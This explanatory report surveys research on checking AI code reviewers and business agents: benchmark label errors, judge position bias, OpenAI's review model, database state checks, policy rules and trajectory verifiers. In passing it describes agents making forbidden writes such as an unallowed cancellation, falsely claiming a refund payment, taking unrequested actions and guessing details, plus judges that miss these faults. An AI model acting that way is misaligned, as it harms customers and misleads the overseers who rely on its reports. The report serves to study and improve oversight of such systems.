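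*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked the labels. The tests for MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, put their assertions inside a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Jin and Chen had taken their labels from the benchmarks rather than from these test runs, so the fault helped hide wrong labels but didn't create them.

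Many of the labels were wrong. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but its example gives 4 for an input of 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, then found that 79 of the remaining "correct" programs failed on valid inputs. Other programs were wrongly labeled "buggy", including 28 that differed from a correct program only in their indentation, which reviewers were prompted to ignore.

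The table shows how the false rejection rate depends on the models and labels.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Wrong labels explain only part of the difference between the studies. Even with the original labels, Farrag's models rejected only about a third as many correct programs as Jin and Chen's did. The models, their settings and the way Farrag accessed them all changed at once, so the study can't separate their effects. (The last two rows also include Java programs.)

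The longest prompt had a similar proportional effect in both studies. With the original labels, it multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in Jin and Chen's results and by 1.37 in Farrag's. Jin and Chen were therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the same proportional increase adds far fewer false rejections when a model rejects few correct programs to begin with.

The rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden faults mainly in programs that the models had rejected. The rates are 5.0% and 8.7% if programs that fail only at numeric limits, such as the largest integer Java can store, count as correct.

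False acceptance was rare with both prompts, at 1.0% when the models gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also gave an explanation and fix. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests, and 85.1% passed on the two strictest test suites. Model judges classified 99.5% of the explanations as identifying the planted fault.

If a company has 100 programs like these and 10 are buggy, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections and produce about nine fixes that pass the tests. That looks worthwhile if a developer will read the review. If an automated system uses only the verdict, the explanation brings no benefit. Even with the explanation, about a third of the rejections would be of correct programs. Some fixes would also do harm. Of 121 fixes proposed for programs that Farrag still considered correct, 35 failed the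 tests or didn't run.

These results apply to short, self-contained functions with written requirements. A change to a company's billing system may involve several files and rules that nobody wrote down. In Kumar's results, models found at most 31% of the issues that human reviewers raised. Some of those issues weren't bugs, and the models were somewhat older, but a false acceptance rate of 1% on short functions is still a poor guide to how much a reviewer misses in real pull requests.

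### Letting the reviewer run code

When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the fix can help show whether the rejection was correct. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fixed version on the same tests. The filter reverses the rejection if both versions pass and behave identically, or if the fixed version fails where the original passes. It reduced their models' average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%.

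In Farrag's replication, measured against the labels from the first audit, the filter reduced false rejections on the Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised false acceptances from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter often kept a rejection because the reviewer had been right. In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some generated input, and in 57 of those the written requirement supported the fix.

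Showing reviewers how a program performs on the examples in its requirement helped less. It lowered the false rejection rate by 1.5 points with the audited labels and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points with the corrected ones. Better evidence can help more. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Farrag, 2026) describes an experiment that gave six reviewers the official test results for changes written by a coding agent. Five rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two judged every change correctly. But a company that has such tests can read the results directly.

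A reviewer that can run code may run the wrong program. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent run Python while it reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. Codex accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run shows that the fix works on the input tested, but not that the original fails. A company should require the reviewer to run the submitted program on a specific input and show the wrong result before rejecting it.

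### Large differences between models

The model can matter more than the prompt. In Mahmud's Verilog study, twelve models judged one module at a time without running it, and they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. The table shows six of the models, with Youden's J calculated from the two error rates.

| Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden's J |
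|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.32 |

Some models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or style, or objected to legal syntax. Mahmud confirmed the labels by simulation and removed six pairs in which the "bug" came from the simulator. A few wrong labels may remain, but they can't explain why one model rejected 59% of correct modules and another only 2%. Farrag's models, when they gave only a verdict, rejected between 2% and 25% of the code that the audited labels marked correct.

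A model that rejects almost all code will have a low false acceptance rate, but that doesn't show it can find bugs. It will sometimes reject buggy code for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but identified the real fault in only 41%.

Asking for the reason before the verdict can also make a model's review more accurate. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. In one reply, the model Gemma 4 gave the verdict "correct" and then explained why the module was buggy. Asking for the reason first, with an instruction to trace the logic step by step, raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points. Changing only the order gave an average gain of 8 points, while adding only the instruction didn't help. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering. Jin and Chen's prompts also asked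 for the verdict first, which may be one reason explanations didn't make the older models they tested more accurate.

Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts per module and took the majority, but accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. Each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93 to 94% of modules, so most of the errors were systematic.

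The study also supports the earlier suspicion that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. On the same 42 designs, the twelve models missed in total 28 of 504 real bugs, which other models had made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 planted ones.

### Position bias and misleading labels

When a model judges two programs, its choice can depend on which one comes first. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, using pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. When comparing programs, the small model Qwen3-4B was right 67.5% of the time if the correct program came first and 75.4% if it came second. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had the opposite bias, scoring 61.0% when the correct program came first and 44.3% when it came second. It therefore chose correctly in both orders on at most 44.3% of pairs.

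The researchers then added notes that praised or described the first program and gave the second a contrasting description, without changing the code. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the correct program.

| Description of the first program | Correct program first | Correct program second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Confident and constructive in tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
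| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the model chose the first program more than 90% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Someone who tested the model only with the correct program first would have concluded that the note made it much more accurate.

These are very small models, but a GPT model in the study was also sensitive to labels. It picked the correct one of two software tests 77.5% of the time with no note about their source. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% when a note attributed the correct test to a well-known model and the other to an anonymous system. Zhao and colleagues tested the GPT model only with the correct answer first, so its position bias is unknown.

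*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that order also matters for larger models. The study compared 13 judges with developers who had chosen between two code suggestions, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer in 68% of the cases where it made the same choice in both orders, but scored only 56% over all cases. For code from chat conversations, Llama 3.1 70B scored 67% and 28%. The overall score can fall below 50% because a judge evidently gets no credit when its choice changes with the order.

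In chat, judges also preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. These labels record preference rather than correctness, as did those in the early work on chat answers.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and accept its choice only if it stays the same. If the choice changes, the company can treat the comparison as a tie or run tests on both programs. Asking twice doubles the number of calls, and it doesn't remove the effect of a label such as "refined", because the label moves with the program. The company should therefore remove authors' names and claims about quality before the judge sees the code. Removing them is also sensible when the judge reviews only one program.

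### Does the judge have any grounds for its verdict?

Dividing a judge's work among several agents can make it less dependent on impressions. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) tested MARCH, a published system of this kind, on pairs of programs in which one was correct and the other had a subtle bug. For each program, one agent forms an opinion about whether it is correct, another turns that opinion into separate claims, and a third checks each claim without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The system then picks the program with more confirmed claims.

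For this to work, the evidence has to be independent of the program under review and differ between the two programs. Suppose the judge is comparing the billing fix that handles only the yen with the one that handles every currency. If it checks whether each returns a whole number, the comparison is a tie because both do. It could tell them apart by checking what each returns for 9,000 won.

MARCH often generated questions that couldn't distinguish between the two programs, and in 76.6% of comparisons it generated the same questions for both. The checking agent's answers also agreed with 80.7% of the claims, which suggests that it did little independent checking. MARCH picked the correct program in only 20.7% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because it declared so many ties. The same model was right 73.4% of the time when the researchers asked it directly which program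 was correct.

Aly and colleagues then let the system decline to answer when its questions were the same for both programs. It can detect this before it checks any claims, without knowing the right answer. It still answered 50.6% of the comparisons, and its accuracy on those rose to 36.9%. These figures imply that it had been right in only about 4% of the comparisons it now declined, so it lost very little by not answering them. (The paper doesn't explain how the system could answer half of the comparisons if it asked the same questions in 76.6% of them. The two figures may cover different sets of runs.)

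The system still performed far worse than asking the model directly, so the result doesn't justify adopting it. The test is more useful as a warning that a judge with several agents and a detailed log may have no evidence for its verdict. The study used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may generate better questions. A company can check its own system by counting how often it generates the same questions for different programs, then run tests on those programs or have a person review them.

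### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI uses a model to review every pull request inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues describe how they trained this reviewer as part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. (The checks OpenAI uses to train its coding models have the opposite priority, for reasons that a later section covers.)

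They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer flags a possible bug in the billing change that would overcharge customers who pay in won, and there is a 70% chance that the bug is real. If it is, finding it now would save 120 minutes of later work. The developer needs 10 minutes to check the comment, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 30 minutes, including the loss of trust. The value of the comment is 0.7 × 120 − 10 − 0.3 × 30, or 65 minutes.

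A reviewer may be 95% sure it has found a spelling mistake in a note to other developers, but a correct comment about it would save only one minute. If the comment takes two minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another five, the expected saving is 0.95 × 1 − 2 − 0.05 × 5, or −1.3 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out even though it is almost certainly right.

The formula also gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worthwhile:

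P(correct) = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

For the suspected overcharge, the threshold is 40/150, or 27%. If the bug would take 2,000 minutes to repair after release, the threshold falls to 2%. A company should therefore accept more false alarms about payments than about internal tools. OpenAI lets developers use written instructions to set how much the model reports, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many findings as possible.

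OpenAI had people assess two models' review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the change, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for review and could use the repository, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computation a reviewer needs. They collected problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then varied how many tokens the new reviewer could use. The new reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code. Extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms. This fits the earlier point that checking an output can take less computation than producing it.

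However, the set contained only problems that an earlier model had found. Some may have been relatively easy for models to find, and the experiment can't show whether any new findings were correct. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as its budget shrank.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, and authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions users left on its comments were positive. Farrag cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most comments from AI reviewers, so results elsewhere may be less favourable.

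These rates are some evidence of how useful the comments are, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Suppose it makes 100 comments and authors act on 50, each of which fixes a different bug. The reviewer missed 10 bugs if the code contained 60, and 450 if it contained 500, but the rate is 50% either way. A reviewer that comments only when it is nearly certain may get a higher rate while missing more bugs.

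A programmer may act on a review comment that is wrong or ignore one that is right. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that comments are more likely to lead to changes if they are short, contain code and come from a review that someone requested. The share of comments that lead to changes therefore depends on more than their accuracy.

This makes it hard to tell whether the reviewer overlooks the generator's mistakes, which is a real possibility because both are the same underlying model. OpenAI watches for this by checking whether the reviewer finds problems that authors act on as often in AI-written code as in human-written code. But if the model fails to recognise a kind of bug both when writing and when reviewing code, the author gets no comment to act on. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, which is more relevant evidence, but it gives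 no figures. To estimate how many bugs the reviewer misses, a company could have experts examine a random sample of the changes on which it made no comment.

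## Checking what an agent changed in a business system

An agent that works in a business system changes records such as bookings, orders and payments. A verifier can inspect those records directly instead of relying on the agent's description of its work.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation and politely tells the customer so. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case like this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which three verifiers reached different conclusions.

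| Verifier | What it examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The conversation and the tool calls | Pass |
| Final-state comparison | The database after the run, against the expected database | Fail |
| Write check | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one happened | Forbidden write |

The conversation given to the judge went smoothly and ended well. Checking the database would not have helped much, because the conversation and the database agree that the reservation is cancelled. The refund agent in the first section, by contrast, claimed a payment that didn't exist, and a query would have exposed the false claim. A verifier can find the fault here only if it has information showing that the agent shouldn't have cancelled.

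In the final-state comparison, this knowledge comes from an answer key. For each task, the benchmark's designers list the actions a correct agent would take. A program carries out those actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) explains that the two must match exactly and that the agent must also have told the customer every fact the task requires. The list for this task contains no changes, so the cancelled reservation is a mismatch.

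The write check is much simpler. It compares whether the answer key requires a write (a change to the database) with whether the log records one. The four possible results are a correct action, a missed action, a correct refusal and a forbidden write.

### How often the three verifiers disagree

Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, one without safeguards and three with a check before each write, for 2,160 runs in all. The main judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, saw neither the policy nor the answer key.

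When asked twice about the same run, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state comparison on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state comparison failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the comparison passed. A company that tested the judge only by repeating its questions would have missed this disagreement.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the verifiers' verdicts or the answer key. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed on correct handling in 84% of runs (kappa 0.69), on the database decision in 75% (kappa 0.48), and on policy compliance in only 65%. After a meeting to clarify the criteria, agreement on policy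 compliance rose to 74% (kappa 0.31). They then settled the remaining disagreements together.

The table compares the verifiers with the final labels. The agreement column covers the first question and is weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. A run is "fully correct" if the answer to all three questions is yes. The judges in the table saw complete transcripts, whereas the main judge's input had a length limit.

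| Verifier | Agreement with people | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state comparison | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

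A judge that passed every run would score 56.8%, and five of the six judges did little better. GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 or 11 of the 11 forbidden writes, whether or not it had the policy or the complete transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6.

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. It may have failed some of them because it applied a stricter standard than the labellers, who had agreed to accept a run if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and then corrected it. Cao and colleagues also found violations in many runs that τ-bench counts as successes. Even so, a company that used this judge to approve finished work would have to recheck most of the good runs.

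Im's definition of a forbidden write guaranteed the write check's perfect score in that category. Im counts a run as a forbidden write if people judged the decision wrong and the agent made a write in a task that called for none. The write check tests for the second condition, so it could not have missed any.

More importantly, the write check relied on an answer key to determine whether each task called for a write, and a live service has no answer key. Im suggests specifying in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write. That isn't enough for cancellations, because the right response depends on the ticket and the circumstances, so the service has to apply the policy to each customer's case.

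The write check also does not cover what the agent wrote. In 53 runs, people judged that the agent made the wrong decision about whether to change the database or leave it alone, and the write check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 runs it missed, the task required a write, but the agent got the content or timing wrong, for example by changing the wrong item. The final-state comparison caught 40 of the 53.

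Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. These agents date from April 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The judge results come from one company's models and only 11 forbidden writes, but the pattern is clear enough that relying on an untested judge to catch such writes would be a mistake.

### Checking the state with code

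The final-state comparison agreed with people most often, but it marked 9 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. Errors in the answer key may explain some of these failures. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks in τ²-bench in which an ambiguous policy makes more than one outcome defensible. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. However, τ³-bench now allows a workaround in one of two tasks that depend on the same clause, but not in the other.

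A matching final state also doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even though the final state was right.

In live use, a company rarely knows in advance what the whole database should look like, but it can check parts of it. For example, after a permitted cancellation, exactly one reservation should have changed, and the refund should equal the amount set by the fare rules. A program can test both conditions by comparing the records before and after the agent's run.

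*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes checks of this kind for 33 desktop applications. Each application has a program that reads its state from saved files, settings databases or a scripting interface. The average task has about seven checks. On 120 finished runs, the coded checks agreed with people on 113, while a judge model that used the action log and screenshots agreed with them on 95. On individual checks, agreement with people was 97.3% for the code and 92.2% for the judge model.

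The judge tended to miss errors that are tiny on the screen. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, the screenshot looks nearly right, but a program that reads the cells finds the error at once. (The next section covers judging long screen recordings.)

The coded checks were less accurate before they were repaired, agreeing with people 85.2% of the time, only about six percentage points more than the judge. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checks were at fault in 76. An automated procedure fixed 68 of these by changing the checks, without altering the task or the recorded result. A judge can therefore help debug code that is more accurate than the judge, although comparing their verdicts won't reveal errors that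 both make.

The comparison also favours code, because the researchers designed the tasks so that a program could check them. They excluded 17 tasks that had a requirement code couldn't check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes.

### Judges that query the system themselves

A company can give a judge tools to look up the records it needs, instead of writing a check for every task. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office software. For all but the search tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge inspect it.

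F1 combines the precision and recall of a judge's passes into a score from 0 to 100. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest on presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest on tasks in the Postgres database, at 1.8 and 6.4 points. Tools don't always make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

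The Postgres results are the most relevant to business records. GPT-5 mini with tools had an F1 of 67.3 on the database tasks, which is no better than a judge that approves every run. The researchers aimed for about half the runs in these tasks to be successful, and with that balance, approving everything gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67.

Shi and colleagues also found that letting the judge take more steps improved its score, but that more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 on the low reasoning setting, 76.0 on medium and 73.8 on high.

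For the airline, a judge that looks up the reservation will find that its status is "cancelled", as the agent said. The lookup helps only if the judge also retrieves the facts that decide whether the cancellation was allowed, and then applies the policy to them correctly. The company could instruct it to retrieve the booking time, cabin class, flight status and insurance before it decides. But once the company knows which facts matter, it can often write a rule instead. (If it does use a judge, the judge's access should be read-only, so that it can't change the records it is checking.)

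### Turning the written policy into rules

Rules based on a company's policy can determine which changes are allowed, information that the write check had to be given. Writing these rules starts with splitting the policy into single requirements and noting what evidence each one needs, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) does for the τ²-bench airline policy. Some requirements concern only the details of a tool call, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation. Others depend on an earlier lookup or on the conversation. For example, the agent must list the details of a booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

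The next step is to translate the requirements into logic. Suppose the airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. In code, the rule is:

```python
may_cancel = (
    hours_since_booking <= 24
    or airline_cancelled_flight
    or cabin == "business"
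    or (has_insurance and reason_is_covered)
)
```

If the customer booked an economy ticket 13 days ago without insurance and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, none of the conditions for cancellation are met. A program that checks the rule before each call to the cancellation tool will block the call, even if the conversation makes cancelling seem reasonable.

Most of these facts are in the airline's records, but whether the insurance covers the customer's reason depends on what the customer said. *Think Before You Act* (2026) handles this by having a model write yes/no questions about each proposed change and a logical expression that combines the answers. It also generates code to calculate whatever the records can settle. A model then has to answer only narrow questions. In the flight-booking system in *PROBE* (2026), code could check 16 of the 20 policies. The other four needed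 a model's judgement, for example on whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change.

Models now do much of the work of translating policies into rules, but people still need to check the results. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the airline policy into 16 rules that forbid particular changes. The rules gave the right answer on 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The test they failed covered the ban on paying for a flight change with a travel certificate. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalising the policy for each of three benchmarks took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated rules. Its researchers still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited the results.

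A set of rules can also block too much. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into code. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. The translated rules, together with some taken from the earlier system's code, blocked 94 to 100% of the recorded runs in which an agent tried to change a record. A single rule that blocked every change would have scored 100%. The researchers measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but did not count how many of the blocked changes would have been acceptable in practice.

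Rules about the order of actions need a record of what has already happened. Cedar, the language that Mondl and colleagues used, evaluates each request separately, so it can't easily express a rule like "look up the reservation before cancelling it". The program that enforces the rules has to keep that record and supply it as a fact.

Incomplete evidence can cause false rejections too. In three of the conditions in Im's study, a model checked each write against the policy, and in the strictest one it could block the write. This did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In one retail run, the model rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation of the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a lookup result, but the model received only the first 800 characters.

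The policy's owner needs to decide what ambiguous clauses mean. Suppose a customer with an economy ticket asks to upgrade to business class and then cancels. The rule above allows this, but the airline may not have intended it. A model that translates the policy may choose one reading without flagging the ambiguity. As with the 30-day refund limit, the decision belongs in the written policy. τ³-bench changed individual tasks instead, which led to its two opposite answers.

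### Using a solver to apply the rules

Some systems pass the rules and facts to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for checking agents' work.

A model splits the user's request into small facts and finds their values in the agent's record. It then writes the conditions in Dafny, and the Z3 solver checks them.

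In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early, so the check fails.

The example also contains a translation error. The user asked for a hotel stay starting on the arrival date, but the formal condition accepts any start on or after that date, so a hotel booked from 18 March would pass.

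Using Claude Opus 4.5, FormalJudge was 5 to 31 percentage points more accurate than simply asking that model for a verdict, depending on the benchmark and the agent. However, the answers used for scoring came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, not from people. The scores therefore measure agreement with models, and any error these models share counts as correct.

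Zhou and colleagues credit much of the gain to formal proof, but on the benchmark that includes travel bookings, a judge that wrote Python checks scored only 2 to 7 points lower. Once a run is over, the facts are fixed values, so Python and the Z3 solver give the same answer when checking whether 750 is more than 800. Splitting the request into small facts may matter more than the proof. A solver is more useful for examining the rules themselves, for example to find two that contradict each other.

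Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses a similar method to check a model's answers to customers. A company uploads a policy document, and the service extracts logical rules and the variables they use. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several models then independently translate each question and answer into logic, and a solver compares the result with the rules. If too few of the models agree on a translation, the service reports the text as ambiguous.

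The table shows the main results for a simplified policy under which customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking and not afterwards.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid | "You booked three hours ago, so you can cancel." |
| Invalid | "You booked 13 days ago, and you can cancel." |
| Satisfiable (true only under some conditions) | "You can cancel", with no booking time given |
| Impossible | The text gives two contradictory booking times |
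| Ambiguous | The models translate "booked yesterday" differently |

The second result depends on how the company writes the rule. AWS recommends an if-then form, such as "if the customer booked within 24 hours, they can cancel". By itself, this doesn't exclude cancellations by other customers. The false answer about the 13-day-old booking would therefore come back as satisfiable, and the company needs a second rule to make it invalid.

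The service also checks only the text it receives. If the agent writes that the customer booked three hours ago but the record shows 13 days ago, the service still rates the answer as valid. AWS gives the example of a student with a fake doctor's note, whose claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains, so the company's own software has to act on them. The service can help check what the agent tells a customer about cancellations, but a rule that uses the booking record has to control the cancellation itself.

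### Choosing a check for each requirement

A company can choose a check for each requirement by asking what evidence would settle it.

If a requirement concerns the result of the agent's work and the company can state the correct value, a program should compare that value with the records. Before release, the company can prepare test cases that specify the complete database expected after the agent finishes. In live use, it can check the parts it knows, such as which records the agent is allowed to change.

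If a requirement limits which actions an agent may take, and the company's records contain the facts needed to check it, the company should write the requirement as a rule and run it before each action. It can run the same rule over the log afterwards to find any action that bypassed the check.

If a requirement depends on what somebody meant, a model judge should answer one narrow question about it, with the relevant clause and the complete records in its prompt. Cases that depend on an ambiguous clause should go to a person until the clause's owner has clarified it.

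For the airline, this gives the following checks.

| Requirement | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy allows the cancellation | Rule, before the write | Booking time, cabin, flight status, insurance |
| The insurance covers the customer's reason | Judge, whose answer feeds into the rule | Customer's messages and insurance terms |
| The customer confirmed first | Judge for the meaning of the reply, rule for the order of events | Messages and tool log |
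| No other reservation changed | State check | Database before and after |
| The refund is correct | State check | Payments table and fare rules |
| The agent explained a refusal correctly | Judge | Messages, policy clause and reservation |

A run should pass only if it meets every applicable requirement, and a judge's approval of the conversation should never override a failed rule or state check. The company should test each check on permitted and forbidden cancellations, including some just inside and just outside the 24-hour limit.

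## Judging the full record of an agent's actions

Comparing a company's records before and after a run shows what the agent changed, but not how it did the task. A verifier needs the full record of the run, called the trajectory, to see that.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order two original black toner cartridges for the printer, or two compatible ones if the originals are out of stock, and to say when they will arrive. The orders table can show that the right cartridges are on their way. The trajectory may also show that the agent signed up for a monthly delivery plan on the supplier's website, or that it guessed which of the office's two printers needed toner and happened to be right. If the agent placed no order, the trajectory can show whether it gave up too early or the website was down. If the agent ordered the wrong cartridges, the trajectory can show where the mistake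 began.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a system from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase. It judges agents that look at screenshots, click and type to operate websites. It gives each run a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked, and a separate pass or fail for whether the user got what they asked for. The table applies its rules to the toner order.

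| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered the right cartridges and nothing else | Pass | Pass |
| The site required a password the agent didn't have, and the agent reported this | Pass | Fail |
| The agent ordered cartridges for a different printer | Loses points | Fail |
| The agent also signed up for monthly deliveries | Loses points | Fail |

Under these rules, an agent that guesses a missing detail instead of asking for it loses points only if the guess leads to an error. To detect guesses that happen to be right, a verifier has to check whether the agent asked.

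*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) judges the full record of an agent's actions on phone tasks that leave out details only the user can supply. The model Kimi K3 met 39% of the criteria that depended on such details but asked for only 16% of the details. The two averages are calculated differently, but the gap suggests that the model guessed many of the right values.

### How the Universal Verifier scores a run

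The verifier works through these steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run. It marks any criterion that applies only under some condition.
2. A model scores the run using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the program keeps the few most relevant ones per criterion. A screenshot showing that the originals are out of stock would rate highly for the stock check.
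4. A model extracts evidence from those screenshots. The verifier uses it to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct the rubric's assumptions. For example, if compatible cartridges come only in packs of two, ordering one pack is enough.
5. A model rescores every criterion with this evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. If a score differs from the one in step 2, the agent may have claimed something untrue.
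6. A separate pass looks for lasting changes that nobody requested, such as the delivery plan.
7. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A last step classifies any faults and locates them in the run.

The process score is:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

Suppose the originals are out of stock, so the agent orders two compatible cartridges. It tells the manager that they will arrive "early next week", although the website says Tuesday.

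| Criterion | Applies? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Find cartridges that fit the printer | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Check whether the originals are in stock | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Order two originals, if they are in stock | No | Excluded (4 available) |
| Order two compatible cartridges, if the originals are out of stock | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Say when the order will arrive | Yes | 1 of 2 |

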